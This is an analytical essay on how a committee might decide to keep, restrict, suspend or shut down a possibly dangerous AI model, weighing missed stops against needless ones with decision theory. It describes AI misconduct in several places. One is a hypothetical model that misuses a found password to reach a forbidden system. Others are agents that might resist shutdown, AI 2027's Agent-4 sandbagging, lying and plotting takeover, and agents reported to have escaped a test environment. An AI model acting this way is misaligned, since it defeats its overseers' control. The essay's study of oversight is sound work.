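# Keeping or shutting down a powerful AI: who should decide, and how to weigh irreversible harm against the cost of delay

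## The decision, the options and the two ways to be wrong

AI companies and the governments that oversee them sometimes learn that a system already in use may be dangerous. Someone must then decide whether to keep it running, restrict it, pause it or shut it down permanently. They usually have to decide before anyone knows how serious the danger is, and both continuing and stopping can have irreversible consequences. Doctors and plant engineers faced similar decisions long before AI developers did, and much of the useful theory comes from their fields and from the study of voting.

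In a hypothetical case, a company's most capable model is available only to its own staff, who use it every day to write code and run experiments. The security team reports that during a routine task the model found a password in a log file and used it to open a system its instructions had put off limits. The model finished its task, and so far nobody has found any damage. A committee of seven people can stop the model, but nobody knows what the incident means. The model may have a narrow flaw that engineers can fix in a week. Or it may tend to ignore its limits whenever they keep it from finishing a task, in which case the next incident could be much worse.

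A real committee in this position would have little guidance. Companies have become more open about how they decide on public releases, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use, even though companies often use their newest systems internally first. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined the leading developers' safety frameworks and found none that provides for halting a model already running.

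### The options and what each can undo

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that a system is either on or off, and the way AI agents work supports the objection. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It has at least two parts, a model that produces text and an ordinary program that acts on that text. When asked to send an email, the model produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. A company can therefore block the action by closing the account or cancelling the password, whatever the model produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks developers to build a graded series of interventions, which runs from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it.

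The seven members have five broad options. The mildest is to keep the model as it is, perhaps with closer monitoring.

They can also restrict it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to do this. A company can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, cut off tools such as web browsing, or bar the model from carrying out tasks so that it only answers queries. The paper covers models that customers reach over the internet, but most of these limits work just as well on a company's own staff. If a model has misused a password, the obvious restriction is to remove its access to passwords.

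Returning to an older model is a larger step. Staff can keep working, but with a weaker system that they know better. The older version may also have the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once when nobody can tell whether going back one would help.

In a suspension, the company switches the system off but saves its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Engineers can then restart the same model later. In a permanent shutdown, the company never runs the model again, and in the extreme case it deletes the weights.

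| Option | What a later decision can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | The choice itself, if the means of stopping still work by then | Anything the model does in the meantime |
| Restrict access or tools | The limits | Harm done through the access that remains; work the model could not do |
| Return to an older model | The switch, by bringing back the newer model | Time spent with a weaker tool; harm from a fault both versions share |
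| Suspend, with weights saved | The stop, by restarting the model | Time lost, and losses to anyone who depended on the model |
| Delete the weights | Very little: the company can train a new model at full cost | The loss of that model and of the evidence it held |

The condition in the first row matters because a committee that keeps the model now is counting on being able to stop it later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown. Switching an agent off also does not restore the files it deleted or recall the messages it sent, which is why the same document makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects as well as for halting it.

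An outcome is irreversible when no later decision can undo it without unacceptable losses. A catastrophe that kills people is a clear example. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies that strangers hold. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-source models. If a thief copied the committee's model, or the model copied itself to an outside server, suspending the original would leave the copy running. Losing a lead over competitors is less clear-cut, because the company may regain the lead later but cannot undo what a rival did while ahead.

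Suspension does fairly well in this comparison. It stops the model as completely as deletion does, and the company can still change its mind. Deletion also protects against someone restarting or stealing the saved weights, but that matters only if the company doubts its own security or resolve.

### A missed stop and a needless stop

The committee can make two mistakes. It can let a system keep running that turns out to be dangerous (a missed stop), or it can suspend or shut down a system that was safe enough to keep (a needless stop).

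Even the simplest stopping device allows both errors. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Nobody needed permission or expertise to press the button. But anyone can also press it without cause, and a sudden halt can injure riders.

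Missed stops are much easier to count. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Not all of these were missed stops, since in some cases no stop was possible. More importantly, the database can't provide a matching figure for needless stops, because a company that switches off a sound model will seldom generate an entry. The seven members would face the same imbalance after their decision. The damage may well reveal their mistake if they keep a dangerous model, but if they stop a sound one, they never see that it would have run for months without incident, and they may go on believing that they prevented harm.

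Those who want to keep the model running have a case to prove, as do those who want to stop it, because the model keeps working while the committee deliberates. Every day it writes code that the company will later rely on, and it may be helping to build its own successor. If the seven members adjourn without a decision, they are choosing to let this work continue for another day.

Stopping can also cause harm. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the very release its operators want to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues warn that withdrawing an AI model can break the products customers have built on it, and that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The harm from withdrawal grows the longer a model is in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come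 to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate more over models that are more widely relied on. The committee's model has no outside customers, which removes most of this problem, but the company's own research still depends on it.

Competition is a weightier concern. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected any slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* set his remark beside one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both men were talking about the pace of AI development as a whole, not about one running model, but the committee would hear both arguments.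 It should treat Bessent's with care because it applies to every stop, and a justified suspension delays the company as much as a needless one but also improves safety.

### Votes, vetoes and expected loss

A committee is a group that makes decisions together under a rule that sets how many votes are needed. An advisory body may study the same evidence and recommend a course, but it cannot order one. The security team in the example has only an advisory role. It can report the incident and urge suspension, but the model keeps running until the seven committee members act.

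A *stopping quorum* is the number of members whose votes are enough to stop the system, unlike an ordinary quorum, which is the number who must attend for a meeting to count. Under simple majority rule it would be four of the seven, but a company could choose a different number. A veto is one member's power to block what the others want, and who holds one depends on the stopping quorum. If the stopping quorum is one, each member can stop the system alone and so has a veto over its continued use, while a stopping quorum of seven gives each member a veto over stopping it.

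The vote also has to have some effect on the machine. In the incidents where Perez judged that a stop was possible but none occurred, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, mostly nobody had clear legal authority to intervene. For physical harms and for agents, people mostly lacked the technical means. The seven have the authority by assumption, but they should check in advance whether they have the technical means.

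Since nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, members have to argue in terms of probability. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is, with 0 for impossible and 1 for certain. For a one-off case like this it records a judgement from the evidence at hand, and two careful people can reach different figures. The expected loss of an option combines such judgements with what is at stake. For each possible outcome, one multiplies its probability by the size of the loss, and then adds up the results:

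expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose that keeping the model for another month carries a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. The actual loss will be either zero or $10 billion, but the committee can compare the expected loss with that of suspending the model, calculated in the same way. The *action threshold* is the probability of danger above which suspending the model has the lower expected loss.

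### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of such a decision is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, builds a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4. Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests Agent-4 may have been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also flag thoughts of deception and takeover. But each warning sign has a possible innocent explanation, and the tools are known for false alarms.

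A joint committee of company leaders and government officials hears both sides. The worried researchers want to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that it may be working against the company, that the entire project now depends on it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring.

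From this point the scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the fault, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI systems kill nearly all of humanity. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members changing sides would turn one result into the other.

After the second vote, OpenBrain first restricts Agent-4, in the sense used above, by cutting the shared memory through which its half a million copies coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question saved versions of the model in isolation and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models only after this questioning. The next system speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the Chinese rival has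 caught up.

The story is weak evidence for stopping, because its authors made Agent-4 dangerous in both endings and wrote no third ending in which the model was sound and OpenBrain gave up its lead for nothing. They prefer the choice to slow down, but they describe *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation, and admit that the happier ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. Their group's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, so it would lose more by pausing. The original does capture the committee's position on the day of the vote, with circumstantial evidence, a rival close behind and a respectable argument for waiting.

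Companies faced decisions of this kind in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all users for part of June after a US government order.

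## Pricing a missed stop against a needless one

To suspend their model, the seven committee members only have to agree that the chance of danger is high enough, not that the model is dangerous. How high it must be depends on how much harm would come from leaving a dangerous model running and how much from suspending a safe one.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from a missed stop and C the loss from a needless stop. If the members keep the model, they lose L when it turns out to be dangerous and nothing when it doesn't, so their expected loss is p × L. If they suspend it, they lose C when it was safe all along, so their expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Suspension has the lower expected loss when

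p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which is 1% when C = 1 and L = 99. A committee that considers a missed stop 99 times as bad as a needless one should therefore suspend the model even if it is 98% sure that the model is safe. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the members can measure them in any unit, such as dollars or lives, as long as both use the same one.

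With the earlier figures of a 2% chance of losing $10 billion over the next month, the decision depends on how much a needless month of suspension would cost the company. If it would cost $100 million, the threshold is 100 / 10,100, or just under 1%, and the committee should suspend. If it would cost $500 million, the threshold rises to almost 5% and the committee should keep the model running. Members who agree about the danger can therefore still vote differently because they disagree about this cost.

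Both L and p are easy to get wrong. The company loses the month's work whether or not the model is dangerous, so L should be the harm that the stop prevents minus the cost of stopping. If the harm is 100 and the suspension costs 1, L is 99. p is the probability of the harm itself, which can be much lower than the probability of a fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model tends to ignore its limits, and that one in twenty such models would do serious damage within the month. Then p is 1%. If one member cites the 20% and another cites the 1%, they may still agree about the risk.

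### When a stop averts only part of the harm

So far a stop has prevented all of the harm. Often it won't, because a copy of the model is running elsewhere, or because a rival is building something just as dangerous. If stopping averts only a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes

p > C / (C + s × L)

| Loss from a missed stop, with C = 1 | Stop averts all of it | Stop averts half | Stop averts a tenth |
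|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

When the stakes are high enough, a stop that helps only a little is still worth making even if the probability of danger is fairly low. But if the stop doesn't help at all (s = 0), no probability of danger justifies it, and s can even be negative, meaning the stop makes things worse.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his example, from an essay on slowing AI development, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your own country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that stops while its rival carries on raises the risk by ten percentage points. If the rival holds back too, stopping removes four-fifths of the risk, so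 a 1% threshold for stopping rises only to about 1.25%.

These numbers are invented, but they show what Bessent assumes when he argues that "the Chinese won't pause". Carlsmith thinks people too readily describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a side does better by racing only if the other races. If each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to race, and a government that announces its rival will never stop may help make that true. He concedes that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless.

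The value of s depends on which harm the committee fears. Suspension averts nearly all of the harm if the fear is that this model will corrupt the company's own code, and nothing a competitor does will bring that harm back. One company's suspension averts much less if the committee fears that somebody will soon build an AI that nobody can control. It may still avert some of that harm, because two careless developers can be more dangerous than one if their safety efforts fail for different reasons.

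### What goes into the two prices

Most of the literature on the cost of delay is about slowing AI as a whole, so the committee can't simply copy its figures. The most direct item in C is the work the model would have done for the company's researchers. This is fairly easy to estimate, since the company knows how much the researchers got done before they had it.

The deaths that a needless stop might cause are harder to estimate. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. If a month's suspension delayed that by a month, around five million more people would die. This is a very high upper bound, because it assumes that the suspended model is essential to the new medicine, that nobody makes up the lost time, and that the treatments reach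 everyone at once. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI short of superintelligence to take a while to lower death rates, because treatments need clinical trials and time to reach patients worldwide.

A suspension of even one month could also use up a good part of the company's lead over its competitors, if it has one. Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead and puts any lead at a small number of months. But it would be a mistake to count both the full lead and the full five million lives as losses from the same suspension. A close rival that overtakes the company can develop the medicine at about the same time, and if no rival is close, the company keeps its lead even though the medicine may come later.

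A needless stop can also make the next one harder. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless and are less willing to pause when it would be useful. He adds that people who give warnings can lose credibility if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. Similarly, a company committee that suspends a sound model this year may meet resistance from staff and executives when it tries to suspend a worse one next year. Much of the rest of his list, such as AI work shifting to the military or totalitarian enforcement, applies to national or worldwide bans. But a short pause could become permanent at any scale, which would raise C from a month's delay to the permanent loss of the model.

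On the other side, L includes immediate damage such as stolen data, broken systems and harm to outsiders. It also includes later damage from any faults the model has planted in code the company uses or in the successor the model is helping to build. The largest losses come from events that leave the committee unable to correct its mistake, such as the model copying itself to an outside server. Human extinction isn't necessarily the upper limit. Several readers who commented online on Bostrom's paper objected that it left out futures worse than death, for instance one in which a few people control the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude.

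### Whose losses count

Including or excluding future generations changes the total more than any of these items does. Bostrom has estimated the harm from delay both ways.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. By that count, extinction is far worse than delay because it would eliminate the whole future instead of a small part of it, even though humanity loses trillions of possible lives every second before it settles other stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if the future is worth the same in each of a billion years, one percentage point of it is worth ten million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a month's suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in twelve billion.

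The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

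(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as 97%.

With a missed stop, each person loses the 40 years they had left (L). A needless stop, which here means giving up superintelligence forever, deprives them of the 1,360 years they would have gained (C). The action threshold, C / (C + L), is then 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%. This depends heavily on the assumed gain: if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

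Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation ignores future generations and treats a life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 times a life of 40, although most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He also says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. His more elaborate models, which allow for a delayed launch, often favour a short pause once the system exists.

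The model's most important limitation for the committee is that it has no option between now and never. The same assumptions give a very different answer for a month's suspension. With 40 years left on average, about 0.2% of people die in a month. If each of them loses 1,400 years, the average loss across everyone is a little under three years. With a missed stop, each person now loses almost all of the 1,400 years, because waiting a month would have secured them. The threshold comes to about 0.2%, or about 2% if the month removes only a tenth of the danger. These figures are still on the high side, since they assume that suspending one AI model would delay the new medicine by a full month.

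In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to the paper. His main complaint is that it leaves out future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström regards the paper's stated limits as a way to publish a reckless conclusion without having to defend it. He also thinks the paper confuses how long people would live with what they want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. The paper also doesn't mention consent. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to support such a gamble.

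Some online commenters made similar points, and Bostrom answered several of them. He wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may form part of a more plausible one and is worth working out for that reason. When commenters objected that living people also care about their children's future, he agreed that this favours waiting, but replied that people also care about their parents, who have less time. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered that countries plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

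One commenter raised a more awkward objection, based on a footnote that allows the "risk" in the model to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The arithmetic then equally favours killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which almost anyone would find monstrous. The original gamble may be even worse, because if it fails, nobody survives to have descendants. Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, only that taking the gamble raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the numbers matched. His reply is fair, but he thereby concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle the decision.

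Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that it had been slow so far.

I find the critics more persuasive on whether to launch, but less of this dispute reaches the committee than one might expect.

The two ways of counting give very different answers about abandoning superintelligence forever. For a month's suspension, their thresholds are one in twelve billion and about 0.2%, and a 1% risk of extinction would exceed both. The moral disagreement therefore matters much more for permanent shutdown and for pauses that last years. For a short suspension, the members would do better to argue about whether the password incident points to a risk as high as 1%.

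### Precaution and very small probabilities

In the 2000s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, under which regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst outcome even when nobody can put a reliable probability on it. In its strictest form, the rule requires them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein softened it by asking regulators to consider the precaution's drawbacks and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

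That qualification answers an objection that Sunstein himself had raised against stronger versions of the principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that those versions forbid every option, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. For the committee, the worst outcome of keeping the model is an AI that escapes control, while the worst outcome of suspending it is that a less careful rival gets ahead and loses control of a different AI. Bostrom makes much the same point about superintelligence when he remarks that "the baseline is not safe."

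The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses this problem in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring decision-makers to apply the same standard of evidence to the danger and to the side effects of the precaution. If the mere possibility of harm justifies suspending the model, the mere possibility of disaster at a rival forbids suspending it, and the principle gives no guidance. If the committee instead asks for some concrete sign of danger, it has an incident report about its own model and perhaps nothing comparable about the rival's. Steel also asks for the least burdensome precaution that will work, which favours restriction or suspension over deleting the weights.

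Expected loss also has trouble with extreme cases. As L grows, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a stop, C / (C + L), shrinks towards zero. A committee member could then win a vote to stop on almost no evidence by describing a large enough catastrophe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström had written that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking such reasoning literally.

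A member on the other side could also describe a scenario in which the suspended model would have prevented a pandemic that wipes out humanity. If both mistakes might end in extinction, the losses are equally large and the choice depends on which scenario is more likely, but nobody has evidence that can distinguish a chance of one in ten billion from two in ten billion.

If the committee ignores probabilities below some floor, it is safer to apply that floor to the whole time the company expects to run the model than to each day's decision, because small risks add up. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each day looks negligible, but over ten years it comes to about 0.4%.

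### Error costs in drug approval

Drug regulators can make similar mistakes. Approving an ineffective drug that has side effects resembles a missed stop, and refusing an effective drug resembles a needless one. By convention, an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that limit would be if it reflected the harm from each mistake.

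They scored the severity of a disease from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same method gave 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, which they used for every drug. They assumed a 50% chance that a drug works, and also counted the harm during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug and others wait for a good one. They then looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the least expected harm.

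The table gives some of their results. The last column applies C / (C + L) to their severity scores, with the severity of the disease as C and 0.07 as L.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Refuse the drug if the chance that it is ineffective exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 87% |
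| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 72% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 63% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

A false-approval rate is how often an ineffective drug would pass the trial. The last column instead shows how sure the regulator should be, after seeing the results, that this particular drug doesn't work before refusing it. That figure corresponds to the committee's action threshold.

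The conventional 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lenient for the other five. The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because a single figure for side effects can't be right for both a mild pill and a harsh chemotherapy. The ordering of the diseases is more secure because it follows from how much patients lose when a good drug doesn't reach them.

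American regulators have only partly adopted this approach, which comes from Bayesian statistics, a way of combining new data with a prior estimate of how likely something is. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but held back on drugs until recently. Its new guidance deals mainly with using Bayesian methods to judge whether a drug is safe and effective. A blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes with some disappointment that the first design method in the guidance is still to calibrate the trial to a false-approval rate.

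An AI company has no equivalent of the disease statistics, so its committee can't calculate L this way, but it can borrow another step from the study. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used their method in reverse, to find what sort of disease would justify the conventional rate. For a typical trial, it was a mild disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. The committee can likewise work out what weighing of the two errors would justify a standard of proof that a member proposes. A member who wants to be 90% sure that the model is dangerous before suspending it is treating a needless stop as nine times worse than a missed one.

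## When waiting is worth its cost

The committee can also suspend the AI model instead of deleting it, which would let the seven members vote again later, when they may know more about the password incident. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value the chance to decide again later, and several writers have since used similar mathematics to study when to launch advanced AI.

### What a second vote is worth

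In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that a developer could build on now or later. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases only building is irreversible, since a city that spares its forest this year can still build the road next year. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make the irreversible choice too often, even if they don't mind risk.

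An invented version of the committee's case shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI model is dangerous and will do $100 million of damage within three months of running. If it is safe, it will earn the company $20 million over its life, including $2 million in the next three months.

| Choice (values in $ million) | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
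| Keep running | +20 | −100 | +8 |
| Shut down for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend for three months, learn nothing, restart | +18 | −100 | +6.2 |
| Suspend for three months, learn the answer, then decide | +18 | 0 | +16.2 |

If the members only compare keeping the model with giving it up, they keep it. Suspending it and learning nothing is worse than keeping it, because the company loses three months' income and then runs the same risk. But if engineers can use the suspension to find out whether the model is dangerous, suspending it is worth $16.2 million, about twice as much as keeping it running. The $10 million difference between suspending with and without learning is the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until the members know more.

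The committee would therefore need a probability of danger above 20/120, or about 17%, to give the model up for good. It would need only 2/102, or about 2%, to suspend the model for three months, if the investigation will establish by then whether it is dangerous. Suspension can be the better choice even if the investigation is imperfect. As long as the engineers never judge a safe model dangerous, they only have to catch a dangerous one 18% of the time.

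### When the argument fails

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. The committee controls the last. If it suspends the model and assigns nobody to investigate, it is in the third row of the table. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives another reason to delay, that the action itself may improve with time. For instance, a company might have stronger monitoring in place by the time it restarts the model.

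Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the developer does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption suits a forest better than an AI model, because some of a model's faults may appear only during real work, which a suspended model doesn't do. Engineers can learn a good deal by running saved copies in isolation. But if the committee could learn what it needs only by watching the model at work, the argument would favour keeping it running under tight restrictions.

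For an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to suspend the model, the prospect of learning more never weakens the case for the reversible option, provided the learning will happen whatever the committee decides. It can weaken that case when the committee is choosing how much access to leave the model. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the effect then depends on the shape of the payoffs. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) explained how better information could make people less cautious today. People who expect to know more later also expect to adapt, so the future looks less risky and they have less reason to hold back now. In the paper's analysis of a product that may cause harm later, the prospect of better information makes people hold back more only if their wish to save against an uncertain future is more than twice as strong as their aversion to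 risk.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more optimistic, finding that the preference for reversible choices holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. It holds if information is worth more to someone who has more choices left. That condition fits the committee well, because a discovery about the model would be of little use once the company had deleted the weights.

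The harder problem for the committee is that both choices may be irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. Suppose that in the example a three-month suspension would let a rival permanently overtake the company, at a cost of $10 million. A suspension that yields a full answer is then worth only $6.2 million, so the committee should keep the model running. A member who calls suspension the cautious choice because the company can restart the model later is ignoring this loss.

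Competition can remove the value of waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though the usual theory predicts that investors facing great uncertainty will wait. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

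### How long to wait

Option value can justify a wait without telling anyone how long it should be. Bostrom calculated a length for the launch of superintelligence, again counting only people alive now. In his simplest timing model, each year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The symbols are:

- p₀, the risk that a launch today would kill everyone
- r, the rate at which safety work reduces that risk
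- t, the delay in years
- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40 to match 40 remaining years of life
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400

After t years, the risk at launch is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. A person's expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

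The first term counts the years lived while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 20% a year, the bracket is 0.2 × 0.248 / 0.0243, or about 2.04. Its logarithm is 0.715, and dividing by 0.223 gives a delay of 3.2 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 9.8%. Another year of work would lower it by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, so further delay is no longer worthwhile. With an initial risk of 5%, the bracket is only 0.51, and the best choice under the formula is to launch at once.

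Applying the formula to other rates of progress gives these delays:

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the 20% and 50% columns, the delay rises and then falls as safety work becomes more effective. When safety work achieves little, the delay is short because people would die waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer. The delay is also short when safety work achieves a great deal, since the work is soon done. It is longest in between, where each year helps but many years are needed. As an exception, Bostrom adds that if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice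 is never to launch.

Other assumptions change these figures but not the pattern. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the 3.2-year delay becomes 3.7 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens the delay. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it, but only up to a point.

The formula is only as reliable as its values for p₀ and r, and nobody has measured either. The committee can use it mainly to identify what its members disagree about. Two members may agree that the danger is 20%, yet one may want to wait years and the other to go ahead, because they expect different things from the engineers.

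### Late pauses and the use of tests

Safety work needn't progress at a steady rate. Researchers can study only a system's weaker predecessors until it exists, when they can probe the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress in the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

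Suppose a system poses a 20% risk. Research on older systems would remove a fifth of that risk per year, or about 5% of it in three months, while three months of research on the finished system would remove 30% of it. A three-month pause before the system is finished would then lower the risk to about 19%, and the same pause afterward would lower it to 14%. In Bostrom's fuller calculations, the best pause after the system exists often lasts months or a few years, and it is sometimes worth speeding up the earlier work so that this more productive research can start sooner.

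The committee is already in the late period, because it has the model in question and can examine it. That favours a short suspension in which engineers work on this model over a general slowdown in which they study others. But rapid early progress is Bostrom's assumption, and engineers who had no idea how to investigate the fault would make little progress.

In Bostrom's last model, the length of the pause depends on test results rather than on a forecast, as in the earlier models. The true initial risk is unknown, with 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

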